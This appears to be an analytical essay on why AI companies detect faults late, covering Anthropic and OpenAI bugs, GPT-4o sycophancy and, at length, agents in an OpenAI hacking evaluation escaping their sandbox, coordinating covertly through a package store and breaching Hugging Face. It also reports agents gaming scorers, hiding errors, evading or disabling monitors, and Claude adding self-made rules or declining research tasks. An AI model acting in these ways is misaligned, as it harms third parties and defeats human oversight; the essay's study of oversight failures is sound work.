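The compiler fault had been present for months before it caused visible harm. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one at random from the likely candidates. If the user sets the "temperature" to zero, it should always pick the most likely token. In December 2024, engineers noticed that on Google's TPU chips Claude sometimes dropped that token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround.

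In August 2025 the engineers found what seemed to be the root cause. The model calculated probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit ones. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.4003 and 0.4001 are tied in the 16-bit format but not in the 32-bit one. Different steps could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token could drop out altogether. The engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch, then took out the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

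The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the system used an approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens, and for some models and batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results. Once the workaround was removed, those errors reached users. The engineers had explained the mismatch correctly, which made it reasonable to remove the workaround, but as with Rasmussen's layers of defence, nobody knew that the safeguard was also hiding another fault.

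Even then the bug was hard to catch, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Failure depended partly on which unrelated operations ran before or after the prompt, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools, which could make the fault disappear.

An update to Claude Code on 26 March introduced a fault that repeatedly deleted Claude's reasoning. This reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made earlier changes. The update was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

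Anthropic says that two unrelated experiments made the bug in Claude Code hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, involved message queuing. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Many staff also used a different version from customers. They could use Claude Code all day, see nothing wrong, and reasonably doubt the complaints.

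Software companies often use their own products to catch faults early, but this works only if staff have the same product as everyone else and use it in the same way. The bug affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, and a person testing a new feature has little reason to wait that long.

### A fault in somebody else's component

The approximate method that returned wrong tokens was part of the XLA:TPU compiler, which engineers outside Anthropic maintain. Anthropic's staff eventually wrote a short piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU, and sent it to the method's developers.

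An engineer has good reason to suspect a component like the compiler last. Many other programs use it without trouble, whereas the engineer's own code has just changed and is usually at fault. But engineers who follow this sensible rule will be slow to find the rare fault in the compiler, and its maintainers will not hear about the problem until someone outside their team has done most of the work of diagnosing it.

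Anthropic had accepted the risk of using the approximate method because the exact one was too slow. While investigating, its engineers discovered that the exact method was no longer so much slower, a change no one had noticed earlier. They switched to it, although this made the system slightly less efficient.

A fault can also arise from the interaction between components that each work as designed. The Claude Code bug involved the program's handling of conversations, Anthropic's API and the model's reasoning. The API was correctly following an instruction to discard old reasoning, but Claude Code was sending the instruction far too often. An engineer who tested only the API would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic confirmed straight away that the API was unaffected, but this did little to reassure people whose sessions were going wrong. According to Fortune (2026), users complained of feeling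 "gaslit" by the company's response.

### Why testing did not settle it

Before releasing a change, Anthropic runs its models through test questions and tries the change on a small share of users. In 2025 these tests missed a decline in Claude's quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it, a test that checks only the finished program will record a success, even though the user has lost time and may lose more if the mistakes continue.

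Where the company ran its tests also mattered. A model can pass every test on a correctly configured server while the routing system sends users to a misconfigured one. Anthropic has since committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

The tests were also noisy, which made a small decline hard to see. The instruction that Anthropic gave Claude Code on 16 April limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers later used a wider range of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and one test showed a drop of 3 per cent. If the model normally passed 70 per cent of tasks and the instruction reduced this to 67, testers would need about 3,800 tasks with each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference, according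 to the sample-size formula for comparing two failure rates.

Anthropic did not publish a margin of error for the 3 per cent drop, and someone who runs many tests on many lines will find a few drops by chance. Withdrawing the instruction was still sensible, because it was easy and users were already complaining.

Engineers might have learned more from real conversations than from the tests, but Anthropic's privacy rules limited which ones they could read, especially if the user had not reported them. Users could see what went wrong in a conversation but not which server had answered, and the engineers who could look up the server could not read the conversation. This silo protects users' privacy, so simply removing it would be a poor remedy.

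Engineers instead depended on users to send reports, which takes effort. One user who replied to bcherny with a list of report numbers called retrieving the old sessions "an absolute chore". The reports also mostly describe failures. To find out what sets the bad conversations apart, an engineer needs good ones for comparison, just as NASA's managers needed to look at the flights without damage.

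### Behaviour with no line of code to inspect

Someone can in principle find the faulty line of code behind even an obscure software bug. A habit that an AI model has learned is spread across an enormous number of numerical settings that no engineer wrote, which made a harmless quirk of ChatGPT surprisingly hard to trace.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. Researchers began checking its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. "Goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, which seems fair, because a rare word is still rare after becoming almost three times as common.

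Mentions of creatures rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time the researchers compared groups of users. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per answer with the Nerdy personality as without it. As with GM's old and new switches, the pattern was obvious once somebody could sort the cases by the right label.

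The researchers then looked at how OpenAI had trained the personality. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, which nobody had intended.

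OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with the personality off as with it on. OpenAI also uses some of a model's answers as examples in later training, so once a few of them mentioned goblins, the next round could train the model to mention goblins more often.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already begun training GPT-5.5 on examples that contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Any company that starts building a new model before explaining the old one's oddities risks repeating them.

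OpenAI fell back on instructing Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI published its explanation after people noticed this instruction and began talking about it. Like Anthropic's workaround of December 2024, the instruction hides a problem without removing it. But OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, so others can see what the model does without it.

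The explanation is persuasive, but OpenAI has not reported the most direct test of it, which would be to train the same model again without the reward and count how often it uses the word "goblin". Retraining would be expensive, and easier to justify for a habit that could hurt someone than for a harmless one, but a dangerous habit might also be harder to count than a single unusual word.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

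AI models sometimes tell people what they want to hear, a fault researchers call sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that praised users' ideas, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring an older version the next day.

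OpenAI thinks that several changes that each looked beneficial on their own combined badly. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer two points above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one three points higher. If the main reward counts for 70 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 1.4 to 0.9. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.0, so a model can learn to flatter without anyone intending it.

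The interaction is the kind Perrow had in mind, but it was not incomprehensible. Some expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company released the update on the basis of these results and later called this the wrong decision.

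The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the new model, and a model that flatters people is likely to do well on that measure. Training had already relied too heavily on users' approval, so the trial had the same weakness as the training. The monitoring of OpenAI's audit logs had also shared a weakness with what it was meant to check.

OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that before the release the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the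 employees are right, though, the testers could name the problem but lacked the authority to stop the release, which is a different failure from not knowing about it.

In their account, OpenAI also seems to have taken longer to detect the problem. In March, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had received puzzling emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from late March, and Altman said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. So the company took two or three days to recognise the worst version but at least a month to recognise the broader trend, and the version it restored still had a milder form of the problem. OpenAI did not introduce a less flattering default model until August.

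There were signs of harm in users' conversations, but OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, not psychological distress. The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. Cases collected by journalists cannot show how many of these crises the model caused. But OpenAI probably could have known to test for sycophancy, because Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

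### What companies choose to publish

The two companies wrote all four reports about their own mistakes and chose which ones to describe. The dates therefore cannot show how long AI companies usually take to find a fault, and they may make these two look worse than competitors that published nothing.

A company can also change what readers conclude by how much it discloses. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. Someone who read only that statement would have thought that no one had expected the problem. The developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin" and was much happier with the longer report that followed three days later (Willison, 2025).

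Anthropic published its account of Claude Code about seven weeks after the first of the three changes, as a consultant quoted by LeadDev noted. InfoQ lists complaints that the account left out, including one that Claude Code passes more work than people expect to a cheaper model. One user also claimed that the instruction to be brief was still there after Anthropic said it was gone. These claims may be wrong, but outsiders have few ways to check them.

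Some users suspected that Anthropic was degrading Claude on purpose to save money. The company denied ever degrading it intentionally. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that deliberately made the model less effective at some AI research. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's technical documentation but did not tell users when the safeguards applied. After an outcry it apologised and promised to make the limits visible, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. The safeguards were not meant to save money, but they gave users a reason to suspect that it was deliberate the next time Claude did badly.

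*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes another case, in November, when users believed that Claude was sabotaging their work. The head of a dating company said Claude had quietly added rules to ignore users' stated preferences about skin colour. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesman, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. He wrote that "as far as we can tell" some of the reports looked like overcaution, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. He had also said that Anthropic limited some AI research skills when training its latest model.

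These complaints could stem from ordinary mistakes, rules that Claude invented and limits that Anthropic intended, which a user would find hard to tell apart. Arbus advised people to ask Claude to review and remove the rules it had made. If his explanation is right, this should help with many of the disputed tasks, and users could check by running the same task with and without those rules.

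## AI agents whose unauthorised activity was recognised late

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent three days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and nobody at OpenAI was paying attention to what they were doing.

The agents were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can attack software. OpenAI runs such tests in sandboxes, sealed-off computers meant to keep each agent away from the internet and from other agents. The agents could still install software packages from an internal store. During training runs that spring, agents had begun leaving notes for one another in this store, a use that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

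Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August. "Nobody" means nobody the report mentions.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent leaves the first stray file in the package store | Nobody |
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message | Nobody |
| About 26 May | Agents use the board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team |
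| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff, who find the board and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store fails and a second investigation begins | Incident responders, whose leaders are unaware of the board or its significance |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume | Staff who had dealt with the outage |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents breach Hugging Face | Nobody |
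| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | OpenAI, as a customer |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises another alert | Security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | Security staff |

The report's narrative begins on 8 May, and the file of 20 April appears only in its closing table. One misplaced file gave nobody a reason to worry. The first sign that agents were trying to communicate was a message of 12 May, in which an agent asked others to upload a file it could not find. That message is therefore a better starting point.

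### The people who saw the board

Around 26 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The report does not name the team or say whom it told.

On 27 June a security tool detected an agent scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders soon traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package store both as a message board and to move around the network. Although this explained much of the activity, the on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

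OpenAI does not give their reasons. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about an agent behaving like an attacker could look like the test working as intended. The clerks who corrected duplicated cash pouches at the Post Office had a similarly ordinary explanation. An alarm is much less informative if the activity it is meant to detect looks like what staff have asked for.

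The agents' heavy use of the store made it fail late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, cancelled the agents' access and fixed the weakness they found. On 6 July OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog, the software's maker. The repair was a good one for the problem the responders thought they had, a software flaw.

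Rebuilding the store also unintentionally wiped the message board. According to the report, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. It is unclear whether the leaders had not been told about the board or had been told in a way that did not make it seem important.

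This looks like the structural secrecy Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. An agent leaving notes for other agents interests people who study model behaviour, while a network scan is a matter for security staff. If each group handles only its own part, no one is responsible for asking whether the two are connected.

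The responders also had a correct but incomplete explanation for the outage, which may have done as much harm as the silo. They knew why the store had failed and how to prevent the same failure, so they had little reason to ask what the agents had been writing to each other. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access and had a new board.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress who wrote to OpenAI about the incident, says the company allowed evaluations to continue after both alerts. That is right about 27 June but slightly unfair about July, when evaluations paused for about two days. However, a pause only helps if somebody uses it to find out what went wrong, and the investigators did not have the most important fact.

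The delay also gave the problem time to grow. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents had the board and unintended access to the internet. In a later review, it found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply over one of the training runs that produced this model. The goblins had spread similarly from one ChatGPT model to the next.

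OpenAI published two assessments of the incident on the same day. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post for general readers, says that they "should have". OpenAI concedes more in the post, because a company is not necessarily at fault for missing a signal it could have acted on.

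### Two companies with different halves

Hugging Face was slow to react too. Its security software linked the first signals into a recognisable attack but did not rate the alert serious enough to contact the on-call team, according to the company's own account of the breach, cited in *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026). When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which AI model was responsible.

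On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity on accounts connected with the package store. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs, but still saw no link to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's responders made the link on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. They alerted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

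The evidence was a hidden profile, split between the two companies. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and had a trace of where the attack came from, while OpenAI knew its agents had been misbehaving and had the stolen credentials. Once the companies shared this information, they needed less than a day to connect the two. It is less clear whether they could have done so on 17 July, because OpenAI had not yet found the credentials and its report does not give the date when Hugging Face found the network name.

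*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. That is true of the breach itself, but alarms went off on 27 June and 5 July, and staff responded to both. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is more accurate in saying that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. The May sighting and the June alert required someone with the authority and willingness to stop the run.

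### Counting the delay

The detection lag was 69 days, measured from the first message on 12 May to the link with Hugging Face on 20 July. It was 91 days measured from the first stray file, 55 from the internal team's sighting, 23 from the June alert and nine from the start of the breach.

The end date is also debatable. People with authority recognised on 5 July that something had compromised the package store, which would give a lag of 54 days, but they had recognised only part of the problem. I think 69 days is the fairest figure for the whole affair and 55 the most damaging, because it measures how long OpenAI took to recognise the problem after some of its own staff had seen the board.

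Part of the difficulty was the amount of activity. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July. Only roughly 1,200 of them used the new board, but they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

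If there were 30,000 agents, those on the board made up 4 per cent, and somebody who read 20 agents' records at random would have had a 44 per cent chance of seeing no sign of the board. But 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. If the agents on the board were concentrated in the same way, and each task had about the same number of agents, reading 20 random records from the unsolved tasks would have cut the chance of missing the board to about 2 per cent.

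Agents write out their reasoning as they work, and these records were also explicit. One agent that came across the attack called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Casar notes that no agent alerted a human. OpenAI already had monitors that read such reasoning but was not running them on these evaluations.

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Like the back-test on Harold Shipman, this one used a case whose outcome was known, and OpenAI does not say how many harmless agents the monitor would have flagged. The company had also used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of this type of behaviour in its review. Somebody would still have had to act on even a perfect alert, so OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot quickly rule out a serious problem.

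### Other late discoveries

Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. Lemieux and Abouzeid, Georgetown University researchers who study such incidents using methods from criminology, collected 18 that were publicly documented between February and September 2026.

Anthropic's Claude models committed the breaches during security exercises that an outside partner had built. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates these evaluations back to April. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and a later review found a fourth that its first search of the records had missed.

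The intervals below cannot be ranked, because the end dates mark different things. Anthropic may have found its breaches well before it announced them.

| Case | Start | End | Interval | What the end date marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: message board and Hugging Face breach | 12 May | 20 July | 69 days | OpenAI identifies its own agents |
| Anthropic: exercises that reached real systems | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months | Public disclosure of three incidents |
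| OpenAI: notes telling a model to conceal mistakes | During training | Not dated | 6 weeks | A monitor catches the notes |
| Anthropic: agents quietly declining a research task | During an experiment | Not dated | 3 days | Staff notice |
| OpenAI: use of a German wiki | By June | Early September | More than 2 months | OpenAI confirms it publicly |

While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes wrote instructions to itself to hide its errors, and often followed them. A monitor was running on 20 per cent of the samples, but it caught this only after a delay of six weeks. If it had reliably recognised the behaviour from the start, it would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of missing 20 independent examples in a row. Partial coverage alone therefore explains the delay only if the behaviour was very rare at first. Otherwise, the monitor was probably not yet set up to detect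 it, or nobody was reading its results.

In the three-day case, an agent at Anthropic wrote in its reasoning that it was uncomfortable inventing new ways for models to misbehave, and it declined to do so. Later agents that shared its notebook also declined. The experiment's usual measurements looked normal, so they did not alert staff. Few people would object to the refusals, but a research team has a serious blind spot if its measurements look normal when an experiment is not doing its job.

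Anthropic also changed its explanation for its breaches, although the facts about what the agents had done stayed the same. In July it blamed the test's set-up more than the models, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards letting them continue. An investigator who relies on an agent's own account of why it acted takes much the same risk as one who relies on a manager's memory.

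The explanation of the Hugging Face attack also remains disputed. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were looking for solutions so that they could cheat on their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think that most already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. The explanation in OpenAI's shorter post is close to theirs. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for a different problem, in which agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work.

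Some of the start dates will probably be revised. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Transluce, an independent research laboratory, used public records that OpenAI did not control to find that agents had probed outside data providers as early as 6 March. Transluce could tie only some of this activity to OpenAI. OpenAI has said that reviewing its own logs will take months and that it has been notifying dozens of other organisations.

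### The German wiki

AI agents' use of DseWiki may be a case of withheld information rather than an organisational blind spot. Nolan (2026) sets out the competing claims in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits there over about two months, sharing tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors.

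The site's moderators noticed a problem and began deleting pages in June. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which suggested where the edits came from. But users can choose any name, so the moderators could not have been sure, and volunteers on a quiet wiki have no obvious contact at OpenAI.

According to the Nightingale researchers, the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site linked to known OpenAI addresses. They infer that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial, since a training run can also end for unrelated reasons.

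Nolan recounts that Reuters went further and quoted unnamed employees who said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after that story appeared. It denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not fully answer the claim about executives, and it did not say when it had learned of the wiki. It considered the episode similar to cases it had already disclosed and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such cases. The European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

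If the employees are right, OpenAI recognised the problem before the public did. The lag in the table would then reflect how willing the company was to disclose the problem, and better monitoring would not have shortened it.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. METR (2026) states that it took no payment for the work.

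The reviewers had unusual access in some respects. They read about 1,300 agent records, most of them very long, that included the agents' reasoning, and they questioned nine researchers in some depth. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, and write that the extra visits substantially changed their report.

OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The review period excluded the message boards of May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' text, although the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The reviewers could not run the main model to see how it behaved in other situations.

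Most of the agents' records were also missing a small amount of activity. The reviewers estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board during the week they studied. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the times.

The reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The reviewers caught the model making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

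The review did not cover OpenAI's own response, which is its most serious limit for the study of blind spots. The reviewers investigated what the agents did and wrote, but not what the internal team did after its sighting in May or why the on-call staff let the run continue in June, and the only account of who knew what at OpenAI comes from the company itself.

Nolan quotes two critics of the arrangement. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Thompson had the same worry about overseers who rely on the people they oversee. METR itself seems to want more than it got here. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause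 investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for, and that six days of supervised access for chosen investigators was no substitute. He also listed questions OpenAI had not answered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission and how often a model used inside the company had exceeded its authority in the past year. OpenAI has a good reason not to publish the raw logs, because they would contain working attack methods and other people's credentials. That reason does not apply to a count of incidents, and applies only weakly to the messages staff exchanged on 27 June.

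### Incubation or normalised deviance?

Two papers from 2026 apply the older theories to these events. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting towards failure much as NASA did before it lost Challenger. They identify four causes: pressure to release products, false confidence from past success, structural secrecy and a decline in outside oversight. They think the danger is greater at AI companies because all four are present at once and most of the companies are not much more than a decade old.

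Their argument that an organisation can complete all its safety procedures and still drift fits OpenAI's timeline very well. On 27 June a tool raised an alert, responders investigated it and the on-call staff made a decision, which completed the procedure, but the agents carried on. The leaders' ignorance of the board clearly shows structural secrecy, and the terms of the outside review give some support to the worry about oversight.

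There is less evidence in the record for the other two causes, pressure to neglect safety and growing used to warning signs. OpenAI restarted its evaluations quickly in July, but these tested how dangerous its models were, so the quick restart is weak evidence of pressure to neglect safety. Nothing in its report shows staff reasoning that these agents would do no harm because earlier ones had done none. Barkett and colleagues mention the Hugging Face attack mainly to show that models can escape their test environments, which is little help in judging whether people had grown used to a warning sign. Their three historical cases, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, are all disasters, and they accept that such cases cannot show how often the same conditions end in failure.

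Lemieux and Abouzeid are more cautious. They regard the roughly seven weeks between the first message and the outage as an incubation period in Turner's sense. But they call normalised deviance a hypothesis, because one episode per organisation cannot show people repeatedly tolerating the same warning. They also acknowledge that they could study only incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed. Of the organisations they cover, only the UK's AI Security Institute published how many runs it had checked. It found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs.

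I would end the incubation period later than they do. The outage of 4 July was impossible to ignore, but the leaders resumed testing within days, with their view of the agents largely unchanged, so it was not a precipitating event in Turner's sense. The discovery of 20 July did change their view, so the incubation period lasted closer to ten weeks than seven.

People at OpenAI saw the board in May and again in June, before testing resumed in July, but they were probably different people each time, and those who dealt with the outage did not know about the board. Vaughan's engineers, by contrast, knew about the earlier burnt seals and used them to justify flying with the next one. A group that never hears of earlier warnings cannot become used to them, so structural secrecy explains these ten weeks better than normalisation does.

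The on-call staff's notes from 27 June and from earlier alerts could change that assessment. If the notes show that staff used to stop runs for less and relaxed because nothing bad happened, Barkett and colleagues would have the evidence they lack. If the notes show that staff took the scanning for a normal part of a hacking test, then staff simply misread the scanning.

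## Reporting schemes, alerts and other remedies

OpenAI has not said whether the team that saw agents using a message board in late May told nobody or told someone who did nothing. If the team kept quiet, the company needs to make it easier for staff to speak up, but if a manager ignored the team, it needs somebody with a duty to act.

### What staff keep to themselves

In 2000 the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken used the term "organisational silence" for a situation in which most people in an organisation withhold their concerns about it. In a theoretical paper with no new data, they argued that silence spreads when employees come to believe that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Managers encourage this belief, often without meaning to, if they dislike bad news or assume that staff act only in their own interest. New employees can pick up the belief from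 colleagues, so a workplace may be silent even though nobody there has seen anyone punished for speaking up.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) followed this up in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* by interviewing 40 employees. Psych Safety's summary of the study reports that 34 of them, or 85 per cent, had at least once felt unable to raise something they thought important. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor, which 37.5 per cent had avoided raising.

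The interviewees all came from part-time MBA classes at one university, so they may have had more of a career to protect than most people. The 85 per cent is a share of people, not of concerns, so someone who raised 99 concerns and kept back one counts the same as someone who never spoke. To judge how reassuring silence is, a manager needs to know what share of their concerns staff raise, which these interviews did not measure.

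Milliken and colleagues found that their interviewees kept quiet mostly because they feared being seen in a bad light and damaging relationships they valued. A law against sacking whistleblowers does little for an engineer whose main worry is that colleagues will think her a nuisance.

Silence seems common near the bottom of the hierarchy, where many signs of trouble first appear. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a magazine survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Later work by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, described by NYU Stern, used one laboratory experiment and two surveys to link silence to feeling powerless.

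OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) already gave staff a channel for reporting concerns when the team saw the message board. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, the policy treats AI safety as a separate category of concern. The company promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, and it checks for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing a case.

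Nothing published suggests that anyone used this channel to report the message board. That would be understandable, because an agent leaving odd notes looks more like a research curiosity than misconduct. The channel would also have been slow. If someone had reported the board on 26 May, the 30-day update would have been due on 25 June, two days before a security tool led other staff to it.

### When a low count is bad news

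Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at work, expected well-led hospital wards to make fewer mistakes with medicines. In a study published in 1996, she compared eight units in two hospitals. Nurses filled in a questionnaire about their unit's leadership and teamwork, and investigators counted medication errors by reading patients' charts and asking staff. The units with better leadership had more recorded errors, and the highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

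Edmondson suspected that the better units were more willing to talk about errors, not more prone to them. A research assistant who did not know the error rates then visited the units and interviewed staff. Nurses in units with high error counts tended to treat mistakes as normal and worth discussing. Nurses in units with low counts described blame and fear.

With only eight units, one or two unusual wards could have produced much of the pattern. Well-led wards might also have had sicker patients who needed more medicines. But whatever the true size of the effect, a ward that reports fewer errors may not be safer. Suppose one ward makes 20 errors a month and reports 80 per cent of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20 per cent. The first will record 16 errors and the second only 8, so a manager who rewards low numbers will reward the more dangerous ward and discourage the safer one from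 reporting.

To tell the two wards apart, the manager needs a measure that does not depend on staff's willingness to report errors. The manager might use pharmacy records to count how often patients needed an antidote. If a ward uses as many antidotes as its neighbour but reports half as many errors, it is more likely to be underreporting errors than making fewer of them. Similarly, OpenAI has now published more about its agents' misbehaviour than most of its competitors, but that does not show that its agents behave worse.

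### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The United crew told their airline, which warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

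The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 to break down silos like this one. Few pilots trusted it, because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over handling the reports, and it has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

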